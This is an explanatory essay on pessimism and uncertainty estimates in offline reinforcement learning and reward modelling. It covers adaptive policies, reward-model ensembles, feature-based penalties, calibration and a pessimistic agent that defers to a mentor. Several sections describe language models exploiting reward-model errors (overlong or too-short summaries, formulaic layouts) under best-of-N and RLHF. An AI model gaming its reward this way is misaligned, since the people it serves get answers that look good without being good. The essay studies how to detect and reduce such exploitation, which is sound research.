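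One example is a driver who has plenty of data on main roads and a little on side streets, which look faster. A pessimistic driver stays on the main roads, while an adaptive one tries a side street and turns back if it is blocked.

In Ghosh and colleagues' locked-doors experiment, an agent is in a room with four doors, one of them unlocked, and sees a picture whose category indicates the right door. If an agent with a fixed policy misreads the picture, it pushes at the same locked door until time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent that uses an ensemble of value estimates and gives more weight to the members whose predictions have matched events so far. This agent often escaped even when only one member had read the picture correctly. An agent that used lower confidence bounds did badly in those cases because the members that were wrong lowered the correct door's score too much.

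The gains were smaller on other tasks. After training on 1,000 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. After training on 200, it solved 31%, compared with 23%. The reported uncertainty was up to four percentage points on each figure, so only the difference with 200 mazes is clear. The improvement was minor on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robot tasks. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because those datasets seldom leave an agent with several distinct possibilities to choose between.

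### A bandit with one unseen arm

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested the adaptive approach on an extreme case of missing data, a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls whose dataset covers only the first arm. That arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. They fitted an ensemble of reward models, which disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

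With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent pulls the first arm all 100 times, no matter how high the second arm's reward would have been. Without a penalty, an agent that remembers its earlier pulls tries the second arm for a while and then sticks with the better one. Its total reward was slightly lower than the pessimistic agent's when the second arm was worse, and much higher when the second arm was better.

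The two outcomes are so unequal because the agent can drop a bad arm after a short trial but keep a good one for all the remaining pulls. Suppose it pulls the second arm ten times and keeps it only if it gets at least six rewards. If the arm gives a reward 20% of the time, the average reward over all 100 pulls is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the pessimistic agent. If the arm gives a reward 80% of the time, the average is 0.79.

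The advantage disappears if there is only one pull, because the agent then has no chance to use what it learns. The advantage also depends on the prior. The dataset contains nothing about the second arm, so the models' estimates for it reflect their design and random starting values. If those estimates had all been low, the agent would have had no reason to try it. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues wouldn't expect an adaptive policy to do better than a pessimistic one in their driver example if no recorded journey had used a side street.

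### Controlling overestimation without a penalty

In larger problems, removing the penalty brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent. Ni and colleagues address this with an algorithm called NEUBAY, which trains 100 neural-network models of the environment on the dataset and treats them as samples from the posterior. It then trains a policy with memory on a mixture of recorded data and simulated runs, each generated by a single model.

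To estimate the value of an action, the learner adds up the imagined rewards over H steps and adds its estimate of the rewards after that, multiplied by γ^H. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Overestimation comes mainly from the final estimate, so longer runs reduce the effect of overestimation. With γ = 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

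Small errors in a model accumulate over long runs. NEUBAY therefore ends a run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalises the signals inside each network to keep the predictions from growing out of control. The algorithm still uses uncertainty, but to decide how far to trust the models rather than to lower an action's score.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. Many earlier methods stop after 20 steps or fewer. When Ni and colleagues ended runs once disagreement reached the 90th percentile of its values in the dataset, the average score on D4RL's simulated running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates became far too high.

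### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results for pessimistic algorithms on 33 datasets and described it as competitive with the leading ones. It had the best average score on seven, but only three of those improvements were statistically significant. They grouped the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage.

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
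| --- | --- | --- |
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

"Competitive" overstates NEUBAY's results on some of the tasks. Its average was below that of the best rival cited in the paper on all four benchmarks: 80.1 against 83.6 and 64.7 against 73.3 on two sets of running and hopping tasks, 21.1 against 28.1 on tasks with a robotic hand, and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes that a simulated ant has to cross. The researchers also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment. This is common practice, including for the rival methods, but someone with only a fixed dataset can't do it.

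Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a cleaner comparison because nothing else changes. The penalty in the table is the strength shown multiplied by the models' disagreement, relative to their average disagreement in the dataset. The last two columns exclude tasks where the scores were zero.

| Penalty strength | D4RL running | NeoRL running | Robotic hand | Ant mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
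| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties considerably lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, as expected from the bandit. But on one dataset of random behaviour by a simulated hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, even though pessimism should do worst on random data. On a medium-quality dataset for the same robot, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, since Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings for that version.

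Another of their tests casts doubt on the explanation that NEUBAY did well by trying things out after deployment. If that were so, removing its memory should hurt it badly. It did in the ant mazes, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. But the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL running tasks, and it rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. Most of the performance on the running tasks therefore comes from something other than adaptation, probably the long imagined runs.

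### Good results from wrong rewards

Benchmark scores for pessimistic methods can also be misleading. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards in datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained pessimistic learners on the altered data. One task was the hopping robot, which has to move forward as fast as possible without falling over.

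The resulting policies often did much better than the behaviour in the dataset, and better than a program that imitated it. They sometimes beat policies that had learned from the true rewards. Li and colleagues report the same effect for several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

Their explanation has two parts. First, a pessimistic learner avoids actions that could lead outside the data, even many steps later, a tendency they call a survival instinct. Second, in many datasets, staying inside the data is a good policy. For example, the recording of a hopping robot stops when the robot falls, so only good hopping produces long recordings.

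One example is a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. A recording ends early if the program touches lava, while a program that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration gives the lowest possible value to whatever would have followed a recording that ended early. A program trained this way therefore heads for the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, whereas one trained by imitation on the same data fails.

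Li and colleagues proved that, among policies that stay within the data, a sufficiently pessimistic learner finds one that nearly maximises whatever reward it is given. If all such policies are nearly optimal for the true reward, the recorded reward hardly matters. A high benchmark score may therefore mean only that the people who collected the data had already excluded the bad options. As a control, Li and colleagues suggest also training every method on wrong rewards and using the scores to measure how much the data itself favours good behaviour.

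The NEUBAY comparison uses the same hopping robot, so some of the rise from 54.2 to 105.8 could come from a preference for staying upright. Training the penalised version on zero rewards would show how much.

The same bias can do harm in a clinic. Suppose records end when a patient deteriorates and moves to another hospital. A pessimistic learner would favour the treatments that appear in long records. This helps if long records indicate recovery, but if long records belong mostly to patients with mild disease, the learner would favour treatments for mild disease. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct rewards won't produce the right behaviour.

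Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy can improve after deployment. They call for datasets in which valuable actions are rare or missing, and for tests that run over several episodes. They want offline training to leave untried actions some probability, because later training may not recover an action that has almost none. But they accept that some pessimism may still be necessary, and they list which datasets favour adaptive policies as an open question.

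### Judging a dataset

A first check, which needs only the records, is to subtract the highest lower bound from the highest upper bound among the other options. If all the bounds hold, the regret from choosing the option with the highest lower bound is at most this difference. If both of the clinic's drugs had 100 records, the LCB rule with κ = 2 would pick B, with a lower bound of 1.1. A's upper bound would be 1.2, so the regret would be at most 0.1, and the clinic would know that B was a good option. With B's actual four records, the rule picks A, whose lower bound is 0.8, while B's upper bound is 2.3. The difference is 1.5, so the clinic can't tell from its records whether A is a good choice or a poor one.

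The records give no upper bound for an option nobody has tried, so the bound has to come from outside knowledge, such as the earlier prior for drugs of this kind, whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If A's 100 patients had averaged only 0.2, its posterior mean would be about 0.21, well below the 0.5 the clinic should expect from an untried drug. The LCB rule would still pick A for any κ above about 0.7. Comparing the best well-recorded option with what such options usually achieve is therefore a good way to spot a dataset where pessimism is likely to perform poorly.

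A dataset can also lack the best option without giving the clinic a reason to choose differently. Suppose A's true average is 1.0 and nine other drugs have no records. Each of the nine has a 16% chance of being better than A, and there is a 79% chance that at least one is. A is still the right choice for a single patient, because nobody knows which of the nine, if any, are better, and each has an expected value of only 0.5.

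The clinic can benefit from the missing drugs only if it will treat many more patients and see their results in time. Trying each of the nine on ten patients would lose 45 points of improvement in total. Even if the trial always identified the best drug, it would gain only about 0.27 points per later patient, so the clinic would need to treat about 165 more patients to make up the loss. A trial that dropped poor drugs early would lose less.

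The reason the records are missing also matters. If doctors avoided a drug because earlier patients did badly on it, the lack of records is evidence against the drug, and penalising the drug makes sense. But the lack of records is only weak evidence of how well the drug works if doctors avoided it because of its price or out of habit.

For sequences of decisions, analysts can run a further check without new trials. They train a pessimistic learner twice, once on the recorded rewards and once with every reward set to zero, and compare what the two policies would do in the recorded situations. If the policies mostly agree, the recorded rewards have little influence on the learned policy, and the analysts should find out why the records end where they do before anyone relies on that policy.

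## Whether the uncertainty estimate tracks the real error

Both the LCB rule and the bounds an analyst uses to judge a dataset depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. A penalty helps only if it is larger for the options whose values are overestimated. Counting records, as the clinic does, rarely works for a language model's answers, so developers need another way to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores.

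Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer at 0.9 and a wrong one at 1.2. If the uncertainty estimates are 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, the LCB rule with κ = 1 picks the correct answer, by 0.8 to 0.7. If both estimates are 0.3, the wrong answer still scores higher at every κ. If the estimates are 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the wrong one, a larger κ only increases the wrong answer's lead.

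Best-of-N selection is a demanding test of uncertainty estimates, because a larger N makes it more likely that the reward model badly overrates the top-scoring answer.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of using an ensemble's disagreement to measure uncertainty. They trained five reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons between answers, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

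Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later derived all three from a single formula. The table applies each rule to invented scores for three answers, using the multiple of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
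| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Overrated by all five | 0.2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Of the first two answers, the bad one has the higher mean because of a single high score, but the good one ranks higher under both the minimum and the variance penalty.

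Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the better answer in each training pair, and its scores later served as the measure of the chosen answers' true quality. The ensemble members were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main tests. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

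"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per question. Scoring answers by the minimum across several reward models, or by their mean with a variance penalty, showed no over-optimisation with either clean or noisy labels. The mean alone over-optimised only with noisy labels. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 70% over a single reward model, while the detailed results give up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

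In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

As expected, training on the mean score also moved the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times under this training, but only about 20% when the language model trained with a variance penalty.

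These results support ensembles when their members make different errors. But the reversed labels were random, so they didn't favour any particular kind of answer. Human raters may consistently prefer longer answers, for example, and all five models would then learn that preference.

### Errors that every model shares

Write each model's score for an answer as

score = true quality + shared error + individual error.

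Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels both the true quality and the shared error, so disagreement between models measures only their individual errors. In the table, the answer that all five models overrate scores highest under every rule. Raising the penalty multiple would hardly help, because the variance it multiplies is only 0.004.

Adding ensemble members doesn't remove the error they share, because averaging reduces only their individual errors. If the shared and individual errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of 1.10 with five members and just over 1 with 100.

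Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined where shared errors come from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controls the starting values and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 for every task and size.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, those at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, agreed with human raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when a reward model had to choose the best of many summaries. Other reward models built on the same pretrained model also gave its choices high scores, while those built on different pretrained models scored them significantly lower. This gap persisted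 at larger sizes.

An ensemble whose members share a pretrained model, like the one Coste and colleagues tested in 2023, understates the error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained with a different seed, and that both kinds beat a single reward model. But neither kind fully stopped language models from exploiting errors in the reward. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

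Using different pretraining seeds can't remove a bias in the human comparisons, because every ensemble member learns from the same comparisons. Similarly, five statisticians analysing drug B's four records would agree closely even if those patients were unusually healthy.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also be arbitrary. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for a question. Suppose one model scores two answers at 10 and 11, and another scores them at 1 and 0. The minimum is then the second model's score for both answers, just because that model's scores are lower overall. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

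### How well five scores measure variance

Even when the errors are independent, scores from five models give a poor estimate of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √8, so the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √8/4, or about 71%. For n models the relative standard error is √(2/(n − 1)), which is 32% for 20 models and 20% for 51.

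With five models, an answer whose true variance is 1 will have an estimated variance below 0.18 about 5% of the time and above 2.37 another 5% of the time. Two equally uncertain answers can therefore receive penalties that differ more than tenfold.

Selection makes this worse, because a rule that favours low variance also favours answers whose variance the ensemble has underestimated. Among 100 equally uncertain answers, the lowest estimated variance is typically about 6% of the true value. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the penalty as well as the score. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is less sensitive to this problem, since a standard deviation estimated from five models has a relative error of about 36%.

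In practice the noise mattered less than these figures suggest. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, ensembles of three were noticeably worse, and most reasonable penalty strengths worked. Averaging the scores removes part of each model's error, so the method doesn't rely on the penalty alone.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. One technique in online reinforcement learning has programs explore by seeking out situations that a neural network predicts badly. Their method reverses this, so the selection rule avoids answers that the network predicts badly.

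Each layer of a reward model turns the text into a list of numbers, called features, before the last layer produces a score. Yu and colleagues freeze the model and train a second, smaller network to predict the features at the reward model's tenth layer. They train this network on ordinary answers that the language model wrote to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It predicts the features well for familiar kinds of answer and less well for unusual ones. The penalty is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, so it doesn't require correct answers or human ratings.

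They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, drawing up to 512 answers per question. Besides new GSM8K problems, they used MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

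| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the later decline. According to the paper's text, accuracy improves at every step up to 512, but the table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak. On the other two benchmarks, adding the penalty to the reward model's score helped less, and using the penalty alone worked best.

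Prediction error was a good measure of uncertainty only when the second network predicted features that the reward model uses to score answers. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the features of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%.

More accurate predictors also didn't produce better penalties. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but final accuracy with them was 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues think the more accurate predictors also did well on unfamiliar answers, which made it harder for the penalty to distinguish those answers from familiar ones.

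### Too little penalty and too much

Yu and colleagues tested how strong the penalty should be by varying its weight from 0 to 1 on GSM8K, after putting scores and penalties on a common scale. The reward model's score gets the remaining weight, so at 0.8 each unit of penalty counts four times as much as a unit of score, and at 1.0 the rule ignores the score.

| Penalty weight | Penalty relative to score | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | N = 512, random features |
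| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1.0 | score ignored | 81.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

A weight of 0.2 is too low. It recovers only 1.3 of the 9.8 points that the best setting gains at N = 512, because badly overrated answers still score highest after the deduction. A weight of 1.0 is slightly too high, because it discards a score that still contains some information. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses only 1.2 points, and accuracy for the same setting differs by up to half a point between the two tables, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

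Too much caution therefore does much less harm here than too little, because a rule that ignores the score picks a familiar-looking answer, which is usually correct in this setting. In the clinic's case, though, a very large κ would mean always prescribing the drug with the most records, which could be a poor one.

Unlike κ in a confidence bound, the weight has no value that corresponds to 95% confidence, because the squared distance between features has no natural connection to the size of the error in the reward. Developers have to find a good weight by checking the chosen answers, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions but much harder for advice or summaries.

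### Why the penalty did best alone

When N, the number of answers to choose from, is 1, every selection rule is as accurate as the language model's ordinary answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's best accuracy at any N was 17.3%, so ordinary answers were correct at most about that often. The answer it scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, so a very high score on this benchmark was a strong sign that the answer was wrong.

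The LCB rule subtracts uncertainty from an estimate on the assumption that the estimate is roughly right where uncertainty is low. On BIG-Bench Hard, that assumption failed so badly that the best of the three rules didn't use the estimate. The combined rule still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% because the penalty was too small to offset the misleading scores.

The penalty did more than avoid the reward model's mistakes. Picking the answer with the lowest penalty gave 22.9% accuracy, at least five points higher than picking an ordinary answer. If the penalty measured only uncertainty about the score, the gap should have been small, so a low prediction error must itself be a sign that an answer is correct.

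The format of the answers is probably part of the explanation. In one GSM8K example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and ignored the instruction on how to present the result. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, the penalty raised a short, correct answer that followed the format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but some present it incorrectly, and that the penalty filters these out.

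This makes the penalty useful on these benchmarks but is only limited evidence that the penalty tracks reward errors in general. A helpful control would discard badly formatted answers before comparing the rules. Familiar answers also aren't necessarily good. Even the best rule on BIG-Bench Hard chose a wrong answer nearly four times in five.

Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty improves on best-of-N in a simplified model. Each answer is a point drawn from a normal distribution, and the reward is a linear function of its coordinates. The reward model is exactly right in the directions its training data covers and may be wrong in the others. If the error varies across answers as much as the true reward does, best-of-N achieves 71% of the best possible average reward, however large N is. With the penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows, while the best possible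 average reward keeps rising, so the proportion lost shrinks towards zero.

The proof uses the same three-term split as the LCB rule, but it assumes that the reward model is wrong only in directions that the predictor's training data lacks. This assumption guarantees that the penalty is large where the reward model is wrong. The proof's setup also doesn't account for the fall in accuracy that prompted the work, because the true reward under best-of-N always rises with N in that setup. A fall would require a further assumption, such as errors that depend on an answer's quality.

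### One worst case for the whole policy

All the penalties so far treat each answer separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this is too pessimistic when training a policy that answers many questions, because the worst-case reward function may differ between answers, but only one reward function can be true.

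Their method, AdvPO, treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the reward model's last layer and considers every set of weights within a confidence region around the estimated ones. Let e(y) be the features of answer y, and let b be the radius of the region. The length ‖e‖ counts a direction heavily if the training comparisons contain little information about it. The two penalties, leaving out a refinement in AdvPO that uses reference answers, are

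per answer: b × average of ‖e(y)‖,

whole policy: b × ‖average of e(y)‖.

The penalty for the whole policy is never larger than the average per-answer penalty, because the length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors. Suppose b is 1, a policy divides its answers equally between two kinds, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the comparisons are equally informative about both directions. The per-answer penalty is 1, but the penalty for the whole policy is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. With 100 equally common kinds of answer, each in a separate direction, the whole-policy penalty is 0.1. It is smaller because the adversary has to divide one budget between all the answers, as in the clinic's mixture of two drugs.

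If a policy pushes all its answers in the same uncertain direction, for instance by making every one longer, the two penalties are equal. A confidence region therefore applies the full penalty to the systematic drift that over-optimisation tends to produce, and a smaller penalty to errors that would average out. But as with the clinic's randomised treatments, it protects only the average reward.

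The refinement subtracts the reward of reference answers, such as those that human raters preferred. The penalty then depends only on how far the policy's average features differ from those of the references. If an uncertain feature is equally present in both sets of answers, it no longer adds to the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimate grows with the actual error. They trained a language model on scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used a 13-billion-parameter one to measure true quality. Uncertainty rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on Reddit summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five of these models instead of three didn't help. This is direct evidence that the estimate can detect over-optimisation, but it doesn't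 show whether the estimate correctly ranks answers to the same question, as best-of-N requires.

They then compared the trained policies, using GPT-4 as the judge and human raters where GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent. The per-answer rule in the table uses the same uncertainty estimate as AdvPO. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO's answer was better or worse; the rest were ties.

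| AdvPO compared with | Assistant dialogues: better / worse | Reddit summaries: better / worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-answer penalty | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| Reference answers without a penalty | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |

AdvPO beat the per-answer rule, but only AdvPO had the reference answers. On summaries, it beat its own version without references by a wider margin than it beat the per-answer rule, so most of its advantage there may come from the references rather than from the less pessimistic penalty. Comparing AdvPO without references to the per-answer rule would separate the two effects, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

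The estimate still depends on the features being right. Jiang and Xie point out that treating a neural network's last layer as a fixed linear model breaks the usual guarantees, and Zhang and colleagues obtain their guarantees only by assuming an infinitely wide network. The confidence region also doesn't correct bias in the human comparisons.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues tuned the radius instead of deriving it from a confidence level. They tried values of b² from 1 to 15 and kept the one that stabilised uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on held-out prompts.

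### What calibration tests can miss

Researchers usually check uncertainty estimates by measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a reward model gives 1,000 comparisons a 70% chance that the first answer is better, raters should prefer the first answer in about 700 of them. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty on this basis:

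- an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model
- an ensemble of eight versions of the language model, each with a small set of extra trained weights
- repeated scoring with random parts of the network switched off
- a Bayesian linear model of the last layer's features.

No method was always best. The starting model's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of method, and starting from a model already trained to score answers generally helped. The average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was typically less than 0.10. The bounds were usually wrong by less than 0.04, although the error rose sharply for the ensemble of small scoring networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

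These figures are encouraging, but they partly result from the selection procedure. When choosing each method's settings, Yang and colleagues first excluded those with poor calibration on a separate dataset. The width of the bounds also differed by method, with 2 standard deviations for the small scoring networks and 0.5 for the Bayesian model. A κ that works for one kind of uncertainty estimate may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

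Bounds can have a low error and still be uninformative. The measure counts an error only when the actual frequency lies outside the bounds, so a model that always gave a range of 0 to 1 would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore also ranked methods by how often they produced confident, correct predictions, with a deduction for confident, wrong ones.

Good average calibration is also weak evidence that the estimates are reliable for the answers that best-of-N selects. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated except on one answer in 1,000, which it greatly overrates with complete confidence. This changes the average calibration error by at most about 0.001. But among 512 answers, there is a 40% chance that at least one is overrated in this way, and the rule will probably choose it. Yang and colleagues did not test their estimates in reinforcement learning, which searches for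 high scores in a similar way.

*Conformal prediction*, which sets the width of each interval using errors on held-out examples, has the same limitation. Its standard guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, but selecting for high scores makes them differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the method to reward models and reports that conformal prediction identified reliable scores better than rival methods on three sets of human comparisons. Wider tests in reinforcement learning remain future work.

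A more relevant check uses the answers that the rule chooses. Suppose developers use the rule to select one answer to each of 200 questions, then ask raters to score those answers on the reward model's scale. If the uncertainty estimates are right, about 10 of the 200 scores should fall below their lower bounds set at 95% confidence, because selection doesn't bias a correct posterior. If 40 fall below, the penalty is too small for the chosen answers, even if the calibration looks good on ordinary ones. Developers can't run this check on a fixed record alone because it requires new ratings, but rating 200 answers is usually feasible before releasing a language model.

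## Irreversible harm and the option of asking for help

If the penalty on a chatbot's answers is too small, developers can raise it later, because a few hundred bad answers usually do little lasting damage, but other mistakes can't be corrected. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls any irreparable harm a catastrophe, and points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Where that assumption fails, a cautious rule may be worth the reward it gives up, depending largely on whether the decision-maker has a safe alternative.

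### Harms too rare for the records

Maximising expected value already accounts for catastrophes, as long as their probabilities are right. Suppose drug B might kill a patient, drug A can't, and the clinic counts a death as a loss of 100. If B's posterior mean before counting deaths is 0.3 higher than A's, B is worth prescribing only if its risk of death is below 0.3%.

The clinic can't tell from its records whether the risk is that low. If none of B's four patients died, the clinic can rule out only risks above 53% at 95% confidence. Even 100 patients without a death would rule out only risks above 3%, ten times the break-even level. The decision therefore depends mostly on the prior.

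Trial and error doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a high reward here without a further assumption, such as prior knowledge of what is safe or someone to ask.

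### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case and can hand control to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a prior over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far.

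At each step, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable under its posterior until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold s. It values each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and picks the plan with the highest value.

Suppose a clinic scores treatments from 0 to 1 and has three world-models, which agree about drug A but not about drug B.

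| World-model | Belief | Value of A | Value of B | Chance that B causes a severe reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is much better | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.1% |
| B is slightly better | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1% |
| B is often harmful | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 30% |

With s = 95%, the agent keeps the first two models, B's worst value is 0.65, and the agent picks B. With s = 98%, it keeps all three, B's worst value drops to 0.20, and it picks A. The LCB rule also switches from B to A once κ exceeds about 1.4. The LCB falls smoothly as κ rises, whereas the worst-case value drops suddenly when the agent adds a new model to the set.

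The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, then calculating the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would achieve 0.75, the agent's worst-case value is 0.60, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 7.5% of the time. It always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

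### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Their performance theorem shows that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The theorem requires the true world-model and the mentor's true policy to be among those the agent considers, and the rewards the agent receives to stay above some positive minimum.

The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and is easy enough to compute from the history. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to describe the event or even recognise it as bad, but the guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it.

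The proof uses an altered copy of the true world-model, in which all rewards are zero forever once the event occurs. No data from before the event can count against this copy, as with the altered hypotheses about an imitated person. As long as the copy stays in the agent's set of world-models, any plan that triggers the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The set can therefore include models of harms that have never happened, which a KL ball around recorded frequencies would exclude.

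If w is the altered model's prior probability, the chance that the protection ever fails is at most

(1 − s)/w.

This requires extreme pessimism. With w = 0.001, s must be 99.999% to lower the limit to 1%, while s = 95% guarantees nothing. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits and the prior halves with each bit, the same limit requires s to be at least 99.999999%, even for an agent that was already nearly certain of the true model.

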